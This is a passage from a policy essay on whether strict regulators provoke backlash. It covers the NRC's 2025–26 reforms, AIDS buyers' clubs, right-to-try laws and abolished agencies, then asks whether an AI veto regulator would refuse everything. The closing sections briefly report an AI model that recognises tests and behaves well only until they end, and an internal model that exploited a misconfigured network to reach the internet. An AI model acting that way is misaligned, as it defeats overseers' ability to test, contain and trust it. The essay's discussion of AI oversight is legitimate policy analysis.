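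Under those terms, zero-power results should help an applicant confirm the physics of its core but do little to prove that the cooling works. The NRC can learn from the programme without giving up its own judgement, but it is less certain that it will do so in practice. Lyman's organisation believes the NRC has agreed to restrict its reviews of designs that the department has authorised. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports new reactors, thinks the agreement between the two agencies commits the NRC only to developing steps for licensing future reactors. The first commercial applications will be better evidence of how the NRC will act than either interpretation. Aalo said in May that it would begin its application later in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers hit Trump's July 4 deadline* (2026).

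Trump blamed "overregulated complacency" for the lack of new reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) slow and expensive reviews certainly gave start-ups a reason to want another route, but they don't explain why one opened in 2025. The Energy Department's legal powers were decades old, and the NRC had been getting faster. It took 41 months to review NuScale's first design and 22 to review the second, partly because the two were similar. The NRC's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that it approved construction at Clinch River in Tennessee that year after a 14-month review. By then, however, the NRC was also under orders to hurry.

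New demand and a president willing to use the old powers therefore explain the timing much better than any increase in obstruction does. A slow regulator may go unchallenged for decades if nobody with influence wants what it is delaying.

### The suit over small reactors

In December 2024, Last Energy, Texas and Utah sued the NRC in a federal court in Texas. Florida, Louisiana, the Arizona legislature, Valar and another start-up, Deep Fission, joined them the following spring.

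State of Texas et al.'s *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory Relief and Vacatur* (2025) challenges the rule that the NRC uses to decide which reactors need a licence. An act of 1946 gave the AEC power over any equipment capable of using fissionable material. In 1954 Congress narrowed this to equipment that the agency determines "by rule" can use enough nuclear material to matter for national security, or can use it in a way that affects public health and safety. According to the complaint, the AEC had told Congress that certain small reactors didn't need licences, yet in 1956 it issued a rule that covered practically every reactor, without explaining why. The NRC still applies that rule, so Texas A&M University needs a licence for a 5-watt reactor.

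The argument is strong for the 5-watt reactor and much weaker for the ones the companies wanted to sell. Last Energy's design produces 20 megawatts, at least four million times as much. The company says its sealed steel container leaves no credible way for radiation to escape, but someone has to check that claim. The companies' lawyer, Michael Buschbacher, accepted that the NRC would still decide which designs were safe enough to exempt. On his reading, then, the NRC would set general criteria in a rule and stop individually reviewing reactors that met them. The NRC would also keep its controls on nuclear fuel, and states could impose their own rules.

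Government lawyers mostly made procedural arguments. They said the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court and several decades too late, and should have petitioned the NRC to change its rule. The plaintiffs cited *Corner Post*, the 2024 decision that lets newly affected companies challenge old rules, to argue that they were not too late. The industry was divided, and developers with more experience of the NRC tended to oppose the suit, partly because they feared a patchwork of state rules and a loss of public trust.

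In June 2025 the NRC joined the plaintiffs in asking for time to negotiate, and they settled on 1 December 2026 without a court deciding who was right. secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), a summary of a filing by Deep Fission, reports that the settlement dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. The NRC conceded nothing about the merits of those claims. It promised Deep Fission that it would work in good faith on a path to a licence, but the promise is not enforceable in court and does not guarantee a licence or a date. The companies can still contest the NRC's pending reactor rules.

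The suit therefore left the NRC's jurisdiction unchanged. It may have added to the pressure for simpler rules, but so did the president's orders, and the two effects cannot be separated. The suit is also weak evidence that the NRC had obstructed these particular companies, because a company that has not applied cannot know how the regulator would have treated it. Deep Fission had begun preliminary talks with the agency in 2024, Last Energy engaged with it only after suing, and Valar had not contacted it by July 2025. Valar's chief executive said it would be inconsistent to apply to an agency whose jurisdiction he disputed. The cost of applying may also have deterred the companies.

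By the time of the settlement, the three companies needed the suit less because all of them were using the Energy Department's route. Valar's reactor was already critical, Deep Fission had passed the first stage of review, and Last Energy had only a readiness review left before it could start its pilot reactor in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026). Deep Fission has also sent the NRC a proposed licensing schedule in its *NRC Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2026).

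All three had told the court that American licensing was driving them abroad. Last Energy had agreements to develop more than 50 plants in Europe, and Valar said it had been forced to start its first projects overseas. The companies had an incentive to say this in a lawsuit, and an agreement is only an early step toward a finished plant. Valar built the Ward 250 in Utah once it could get permission there.

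### Buyers' clubs

Patients with AIDS went around the FDA with much less political help. In the late 1980s they formed buyers' clubs, which imported or made drugs that the agency had not approved and sold them to members, often close to cost. The best known were in New York, San Francisco and Dallas.

Obstruction by the FDA was only part of the reason people with AIDS turned to unapproved drugs. The agency approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987 after a review of less than four months. But AZT was toxic and did not work for long, and the FDA did not approve a second antiviral drug for AIDS until October 1991. A faster regulator could not have approved effective drugs that nobody had yet discovered, and people who expected to die within a year or two were willing to try almost anything.

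Many of the drugs the clubs sold turned out to be useless. One of the most popular, dextran sulfate, blocked the virus in the laboratory and had been sold in Japan for years for other purposes, but researchers found that patients who swallowed it absorbed almost none. Clubs also sold unofficial copies of an experimental drug called ddC, but suspended sales after tests found that the dose varied widely between batches. Patients had been right to want ddC, which the FDA approved in 1992, but they had no reliable way to tell what was in the capsules.

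The FDA mostly tolerated the AIDS buyers' clubs. In July 1988 it announced that patients could import small quantities of unapproved drugs for their own use, which made part of the trade semi-official. Patients and their doctors also began running their own trials. One of these, in San Francisco, helped persuade the FDA in 1989 to approve inhaled pentamidine, which prevents a pneumonia that was killing many people with AIDS. Activists were also protesting outside the FDA's offices, so the clubs were not the only reason it gave patients earlier access to experimental drugs. But the agency learned something from these workarounds about what patients would accept, and it kept the power to decide which drugs companies could sell.

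### Right-to-try

Campaigners later sought a legal right to what the clubs had done informally. The Abigail Alliance sued the FDA, arguing that dying patients had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed early safety tests. A panel of three federal judges agreed in 2006, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 2007. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, then promoted "right-to-try" laws in the states. About 40 states had passed one by May 2018, when Trump signed a federal version.

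The federal law covers patients with life-threatening diseases who have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial. They may ask a company for an experimental drug that has completed the first phase of testing in people. A doctor must agree and the patient must consent in writing, but neither the FDA nor an ethics board has to agree. The company must report its use of the law to the FDA each year.

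Hardly anyone has used the federal Right to Try Act. A year after it passed, the public knew of only two patients who had received drugs under it, one with brain cancer and one with the nerve disease ALS. The FDA's annual summaries count drugs rather than patients, and include only a handful each year. Patients continued to use expanded access, the FDA's own procedure for obtaining experimental drugs outside a trial. GAO found in 2017 that the FDA had received nearly 5,800 such requests in four years and allowed 99 percent of them, usually answering emergency requests within hours.

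So the main obstacle was companies, not the FDA, and the law does not require them to supply anything. They may have too little of the drug, or fear that a very sick patient's death will harm its reputation. Most also want to avoid annoying the agency that will decide whether they can sell it. The 99 percent figure leaves out patients whom companies refused before anyone asked the FDA, and the paperwork may have put off some doctors. But removing the FDA from the process did not help either group much.

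The right-to-try law came more from a political campaign against the FDA than from the agency's refusals. So few people use it that it has barely weakened the FDA, and the agency has learned almost nothing from it. The law generally prevents the FDA from counting a bad outcome against a drug when deciding whether to approve it, unless the outcome is critical to judging the drug's safety. One ALS patient received a stem-cell treatment called NurOwn, which failed in a large trial in 2020. Three years later, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 1 that its maker had not shown it worked.

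## When obstruction leads to reform or abolition

Going around a regulator usually leaves it in place, but some critics of over-caution predict that a strict regulator will eventually provoke a backlash against itself. Their argument has four premises.

Premise 1: A regulator that refuses or delays too much creates losers.

Premise 2: The losers organise.

Premise 3: Politicians respond by weakening or abolishing the regulator.

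Premise 4: The correction overshoots, so the regulator ends up laxer than the hazards justify.

The warning depends on the fourth premise. If politicians removed only the excess caution, a backlash would be good news.

### A backlash that took decades

For most of the NRC's first 40 years, few people noticed losing anything because of it, since hardly any utilities wanted a new reactor and the backfit rule protected the owners of old ones. That changed when demand for reactors returned and politicians in both parties began to support nuclear power as a source of low-carbon electricity. Harrell (2026), who runs the conservative clean-energy group ClearPath, told a House subcommittee that the result was "nearly a decade of aligned action" by Congress, the White House and the agencies. So the first two premises held for the NRC only once influential people wanted reactors.

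Congress began with a mild reform, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of January 2019, which capped the annual fees of operating reactors and required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a licensing framework for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed 393 to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. That act roughly halved the hourly fees for advanced-reactor applicants and required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025, which kept safety and security but added that the agency enables the use of nuclear technology.

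Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the change in effect told the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum of safety. The change could have that effect, but its wording doesn't require it. Telling a regulator to consider the benefits of what it regulates is a reasonable remedy for over-caution, though the result depends largely on who decides which limits are unnecessary.

### The order of May 2025

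Ten months after the ADVANCE Act passed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, in which he accused the agency of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the downsides. He told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year, with caps on the fees it could collect to enforce these deadlines. He also told it to revise all its regulations, proposing the changes within nine months and issuing final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026.

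The order also called for staff cuts but allowed some functions, such as new reactor licensing, to grow. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing him of misconduct. The Supreme Court has since ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) quotes Robert Menendez, a Democratic congressman, as saying that more than 400 career staff had left since January 2025, with safety teams among the hardest hit. That is about one in seven of the agency's employees. In February 2026 the NRC began reorganising to combine licensing and inspection within each of its main lines of work.

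The FDA hired reviewers to meet its deadlines and still seems to have rushed some decisions. The NRC has to meet tighter deadlines after losing much of its experienced staff, so its position is riskier.

Obstruction alone also doesn't explain why the response became much harsher in 2025, just after Congress had passed a reform with almost no opposition. The main change was a new president willing to dismiss officials to get more nuclear power.

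### Faster decisions under the old rules

TerraPower applied in March 2024 for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC began its formal review in May 2024 and authorised the permit in March 2026. According to the NRC (2026), this was the first approval in more than 40 years of a reactor not cooled by ordinary water, and staff finished the technical review in less than 18 months. The agency had originally planned to take 27 months.

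The process still took 22 months from the start of the review, or two years from the application. The order would allow 18 months for permission to both build and run a reactor, whereas TerraPower still needs a separate operating licence. More than half of the review period came before the order, and the NRC did the review under its old licensing rules. Evidently, a determined agency could speed up a good deal without rewriting its rules.

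Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, said the NRC was conducting such reviews at "unprecedented speed" without lowering its safety standards. Lyman thought the NRC had rushed, pointing out that sodium can catch fire and that the design has no conventional containment building. The company says other barriers will hold the radioactive material in, and the NRC's staff put off a final judgement on whether they are good enough. A construction permit normally leaves some questions for the operating licence, so this doesn't prove the decision was bad. But the later review will come after TerraPower has spent billions of dollars on the plant, when refusal would be much harder.

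Part 53, the framework that Congress ordered in 2019, became final in March 2026. Older rules assumed water-cooled reactors, so companies with other designs had to request a series of exemptions. Part 53 sets safety standards for any reactor technology and gives companies more freedom to use risk analysis to show how they will meet them. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expected approvals in 18 months or less and thought application costs might fall by half or more. The NRC's 2023 analysis of a draft estimated savings of $53.6 million to $68.2 million for a single applicant, including the agency's costs. That is only 11 to 14 percent of the $500 million that NuScale said it spent on its first application.

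The NRC finished Part 53 well before the deadline at the end of 2027, but more than seven years after Congress asked for it. It took that long partly because of procedure, but also because many companies considered the earlier drafts unusable and the commissioners had the staff revise them.

### A rewrite that ran late

Nuclear News reported that NRC officials said on 12 March 2026 they were on target to finish the order's rules by 23 November. The deadline for proposed rules had already passed, with most proposals unpublished. By May, the chairman, Ho Nieh, had conceded that some final rules would be late. The table compares Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2025) with the September 2026 edition.

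| Rule | Final date expected in December 2025 | Final date expected in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested licensing hearings | 23 November 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| Designs the Energy or War Department has authorised | 23 November 2026 | 4 November 2026 |
| Security | 23 November 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Microreactors | 28 August 2026 | 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | 24 June 2026 | 8 February 2027 |
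| Radiation protection, including ALARA | 23 November 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 23 November 2026 | 26 February 2027 |

The NRC announced the final versions of the first two rules in October. By the deadline it had finalised at least six others under the order, covering subjects such as fees, records requests and uncontested hearings. It had also set conditional expiry dates for some old requirements, including the aircraft-impact rule that had made Westinghouse redesign a building. On 12 November it announced another rule, which would narrow the work of its independent safety advisers, but comments on it were open until 17 December. Most of the completed rules changed procedures or fees. Under the September schedule, the rules that most affect how safe a plant must be were due in 2027.

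Nieh blamed the work of answering public comments and the new requirement for White House review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) puts the average review of an NRC rule at 70 days, including a rule on credit ratings that had been waiting for 358 days. The median for the 20 completed reviews was about 50 days. A significant rule must go through review twice, as a proposal and in its final form.

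White House review accounts for less than a third of the delay to the main licensing proposal. The NRC had planned to publish it on 23 February 2026 but published it on 16 July, 143 days late. The White House had it for 41 of those days. The NRC didn't send it there until 20 May, 86 days after the planned publication date. A likely reason is the number of rules the agency was working on. It usually works on three to six a year, but in May 2026 it had 33 under way, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear EOs* (2026).

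Procedure slowed the loosening of the rules by months rather than years. An NRC official said the agency was doing in about two years what would normally take five to seven. It saved time partly by shortening public consultation. The main licensing proposal ran to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and the public had 46 days to comment on it.

Attempts to tighten the rules have had less help. In December 2007 the NRC proposed security measures for a deep underground repository for nuclear waste. It still had not finished that rule in February 2026, when it dropped it along with two others that would have protected spent fuel. *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency cited its new priorities under the order. There was little urgency because the government never built the repository,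 but the contrast suggests that the same procedures delay a rule much less when a president wants it. The courts could still undo some of that advantage by striking down a looser rule.

### Whether the correction has gone too far

A regulator can become much more lenient without becoming too lenient. In the model of blame, an official approved products with a risk of up to 1.1 percent, although the right threshold was 10 percent. If a reform raised the threshold to 9 percent, critics could truthfully say that the regulator was accepting eight times as much risk as before, but the regulator would still be slightly too strict.

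Little evidence yet exists on whether the changes have made reactors less safe. No new commercial reactor has operated under the revised rules, and serious accidents are too rare to reveal a change in so short a time. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the NRC took 71 of its more serious enforcement actions in 2025, down from 73 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average. This suggests that enforcement has not collapsed overall, though many of the cases probably began before the order. In 2026 the NRC also scaled back routine oversight of operating reactors, which Nieh justified by citing the industry's good safety record.

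The evidence on independence is more worrying. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, wrote that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly by sending its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this in an interview for *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). He said the NRC still made its own decisions and would take longer than 18 months to review an application if safety required it. But under the order, the deadlines should be extended only when the applicant is at fault. If the final rules follow the order, Nieh's promise will depend on commissioners whom the president can dismiss for allowing the extra time.

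Some supporters of reform are uneasy too. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that favours nuclear power, told a Senate subcommittee that the NRC had stopped publishing all of its commissioners' votes, which made its work harder to check. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked for a public meeting with the commissioners about the new rules as a whole. Nieh (2026) replied that the commissioners had planned one but decided to rely on staff meetings about each rule instead.

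The sharpest dispute in Congress was over the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that reviews reactor designs for the NRC. Trump ordered the agency to cut the committee to the legal minimum and have it concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. A Republican bill would have let the committee review applications only when the NRC asked. Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez replied that the committee had found a cooling problem in NuScale's design and a corrosion problem in one of Kairos's. Both designs were new, so a committee limited to novel technology might still have examined them, but one that had to wait for a request might not have.

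Congress left that bill out of the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* lists the act's four nuclear measures. One lets the NRC skip hearings that nobody has requested, another simplifies licensing for uranium enrichment, a third helps the NRC pay its senior managers competitively, and the fourth requires the Energy Department to disclose more about how it authorises reactors. Congress has therefore corrected some of what the president's campaign damaged or left out. Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat, has warned that his party's support for nuclear bills would "evaporate" if Trump fired another commissioner.

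The fourth premise is plausible for the NRC but unproven. The agency has lost staff and independence it would need to resist a bad application, but it has not yet approved a reactor known to be unsafe.

### Agencies that Congress did abolish

Congress has abolished regulators before, so the backlash argument has some history to draw on. Three American cases are especially relevant.

| Agency | Years | Main complaint | Who handled safety afterwards |
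|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1946–1975 | It promoted the industry it regulated and was too lenient | The new NRC |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | 1938–1984 | It kept out new airlines and held fares up | The FAA, which had done so since 1958 |
| Interstate Commerce Commission | 1887–1995 | It protected railways and truckers from competition | The Transportation Department, which had done so since the 1960s |

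Congress voted to split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The commission's critics thought it had played down doubts about safety, including its own experts' doubts about whether emergency cooling would work. The oil crisis also made Congress want an agency that would develop all kinds of energy. Neither reason had anything to do with over-caution. Trump has since told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its mission includes "facilitating nuclear power". This partly restores the arrangement Congress rejected, in which one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

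The Civil Aeronautics Board came much closer to blanket obstruction. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a scheduled airline and granted none. Yet most of the established airlines supported it, and passengers never organised much against it. Comparison with airlines that flew only within California or Texas damaged the board. These airlines were outside its authority and charged about half as much for similar distances. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the difference in hearings in 1975, and President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to the board, where he began loosening the rules. Congress voted in 1978 to phase the board out.

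The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted even longer. Economists had criticised it for decades before Congress freed most trucking and railway prices in 1980, and it survived another 15 years with little to do. The large trucking companies and the truck drivers' union had defended it. In both cases abolition came even though the winners from regulation were better organised than the losers, so the second premise isn't necessary for abolition.

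These two agencies mainly controlled prices and competition, so Congress could close them without leaving a hazard unregulated. The FAA continued to inspect planes for safety after 1984. Closing an over-cautious safety regulator is harder, because the hazard remains and someone else has to deal with it.

Congress appears never to have abolished a major safety regulator for being too cautious. It usually just overrules the unpopular decision. When the FDA moved to ban saccharin in 1977 because large doses had caused cancer in rats, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. It similarly banned a seat-belt device that drivers hated but kept NHTSA. In 1981 the Reagan administration wanted to close the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates hazards such as flammable clothing and dangerous toys. Congress kept the commission but cut its budget and made it rely more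 on voluntary standards.

A safety regulator can avoid abolition and still lose much of its power. When governments do break up safety regulators, the reason is more often laxity than over-caution. The United States dissolved the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster. These two cases are not a systematic count, but they fit the model in which regulators are blamed more for accidents than for delays.

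### Britain's attempt at reform

Britain has tried to make nuclear regulation less cautious without dismissing the regulators. In 2025 the government set up a taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist who had run the country's competition authority. In its final report, in November, the taskforce described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It blamed overlapping regulators, a preference for process over results, and too much effort spent reducing small risks.

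The taskforce made 47 recommendations. The most important was to create a single commission to make the final decisions on nuclear projects, so that companies would no longer need separate agreement from several bodies. The taskforce also called for clearer limits on how much companies must spend on reducing risks that are already low, which is close to what Katy Huff, the former US assistant secretary, had expected the NRC to do with ALARA.

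One of the taskforce's best-known examples was the roughly £700 million that the builders of Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, were spending to protect fish. That example concerns environmental law, so a less cautious radiation regulator would not have saved the money. Conservation groups also disputed the taskforce's account of how much nature rules add to the cost of nuclear projects.

The government accepted the recommendations in principle. Many of them need legislation, and British reactors take so long to build that nobody will know for years whether the changes made them cheaper. But the taskforce reached much the same diagnosis as Trump and proposed a fix that leaves the regulators independent, so a government can evidently try to reform a safety regulator it thinks is too strict without taking away its independence.

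## Whether an AI guardian would come to refuse everything

The regulators described so far all approved things, if slowly. The fear is that an AI guardian with the power to veto advanced AI systems would end up approving nothing. According to this argument, the guardian takes more blame for harm it permits than for benefits it delays, and no accepted test can show that an advanced AI system is safe. Because the guardian would never have the evidence to defend an approval, it would refuse every application or ask for more testing.

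### Which proposals include a veto

Several American bills of 2026 would let the government stop an AI model, but they do it in different ways.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the guardian could stop |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced on 3 December | The release of any advanced model it has not approved |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Discussion draft | The release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and overly rapid growth in capabilities |
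| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised bill | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Unveiled in July | Models that the Department of Homeland Security considers too dangerous |
| Draft international agreement | Researchers' proposal | All training above a certain size, and medium-sized training until approved |

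*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would set up a full licensing system, so a new model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to block a model, so a slow or timid regulator would let models through. The first version of the FRONTIER Act relied on audits, transparency and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

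The SAFE AI Act mixes the two approaches. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises due process. If the regulator fell behind in writing standards, the effect would depend on whether companies could release models in the meantime.

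Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December. The three Commerce Department bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could satisfy the federal guardian and still fail a stricter test in California or New York. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would have overridden those state laws.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the broadest veto in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, first circulated in 2025. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need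 approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would forbid training runs as large as some already completed, though people could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would track AI chips and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

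### Who would be blamed for waiting

The political pressure of 2026 gives some support to the claim that a guardian would fear harm more than delay, since an official appointed under that pressure would know that preventing harm was the priority. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to adopt mandatory safety standards, citing a summer of incidents involving AI agents. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet department to police the industry. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalled that Congress had left social media companies to regulate themselves and wrote, "We cannot fail here."

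If a single guardian controlled advanced AI worldwide, nobody could compare countries, as critics and defenders of the FDA did, to see what harm its refusals had caused or prevented.

But an AI company waiting for approval knows what it has lost and can afford to tell everyone, unlike a patient who never hears of the drug that would have saved him. A national guardian would also have to worry about foreign rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Officials who refused a model in January could be blamed for a lost lead by the summer. A worldwide body would therefore have a much stronger incentive to refuse than a national one.

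Fear of blame might also make a guardian strict about the wrong things. It might guard more against a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, which would lead to a scandal and a hearing, than against a system that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to blame the guardian.

### What a safety test could prove

A guardian needs some way to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Engineers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably say why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a worry raised by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*

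The difficulty depends on how safe a system has to be. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a simple model of testing in which a system with a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability *r*. A system with a 10 percent risk would pass three tests in a row 73 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk 51 percent of the time. Tests like these can identify terrible systems but can't easily separate bad ones from fairly good ones.

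Suppose the guardian requires enough tests that a system with an unacceptable risk would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. It needs 29 straight passes if it will accept a risk of up to 10 percent, but about 30,000 if it will accept only one in 10,000, the right threshold in the earlier example of an enormous harm. Even then, a system that can recognise tests might pass them all, however risky it is.

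A guardian can decide in stages, though. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the AI Kill Switch Act would let regulators respond in steps, by throttling a model's abilities, limiting access to it, suspending it or shutting it down. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to build the technical means to do this. A regulator with these options can approve a model for a small group of users, watch what happens and then widen access, much as the FAA let airliners fly farther from an airport as their engines proved reliable.

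Inspectors can also check some safety measures, such as network security, without knowing a model's intentions, which are much harder to inspect. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new regulation but supports security requirements for the computers on which companies train models. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a misconfigured network to get limited internet access, and the company paused some training while it improved its safeguards.

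Lorica is more doubtful about rules against AI that improves itself, because nobody has an enforceable definition of self-improvement. It is unclear, for example, whether using a coding agent to tidy up a training program would count. He also asks who would decide that a model was safe enough to help build its successor. A vague rule makes refusal easier to defend, since an official can always say that an application might fall under it.

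So the lack of a test is a weak reason to expect a guardian to refuse next year's slightly better model, but a much stronger reason to expect it to refuse superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when systems are so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a long record of safe smaller models would not show that superintelligence is safe, and an honest guardian might have to keep refusing it.

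### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to publicize the danger of superintelligence, has given the most detailed argument against a long delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure most of what kills them.

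Bostrom adopts a "person-affecting" view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

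(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

Waiting may be better than launching now if researchers can make the system safer in the meantime. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. People die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before superintelligence and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 afterwards. The best time to wait is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

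or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to a few cases.

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages are proportions of the remaining risk, so a 10 percent fall reduces a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. With each year of waiting, roughly 2.5 percent of living people lose their chance of a much longer life, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety work reduces the risk by a comparable amount. When progress is slow, it doesn't, so under the model the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone.

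Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after someone has built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before anyone has deployed it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He expects the easy discoveries to run out soon after that. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

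Bostrom's results depend heavily on leaving out future generations. He notes that his earlier work, which counted them, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Extinction would prevent the future lives that a ten-year wait would only delay. Häggström finds the omission reckless. He argues that most people care about what happens after they die, and that few would take a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000.

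Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a blanket prohibition, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. That requirement could also block superintelligence for a long time, because nobody has a way to hold such a vote. But if people did vote and most said no, it would be hard to call the guardian over-cautious for enforcing their decision.

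The paper is therefore useful for showing how delay harms people alive now. It is a guide to how strict a guardian should be only for someone who is indifferent to whether humanity continues.

### How a pause might become permanent

Bostrom warns that a brief pause might become a "permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He suggests that officials could decide on each launch date to wait a little longer, because people often put off something unpleasant when the discomfort is immediate, like a swimmer who keeps delaying getting into cold water.

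The other mechanism doesn't depend on such a weakness. Suppose healthy 50-year-olds run the guardian and would rather wait 20 years for a safer launch. Twenty years later they have retired, and a new group of healthy 50-year-olds has the same reason to wait. Each group makes a sensible choice for itself, yet the launch never happens. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing, and a worldwide AI guardian would fit that description.

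Matthew Barnett made a related argument in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Some moratoriums on technology end quickly, as the one on recombinant DNA research did, while others become lasting bans, as with human cloning. Barnett thought that campaigning for a pause of no fixed length could lead to a lasting ban, and that enforcing it would require increasingly drastic measures as computers improved.

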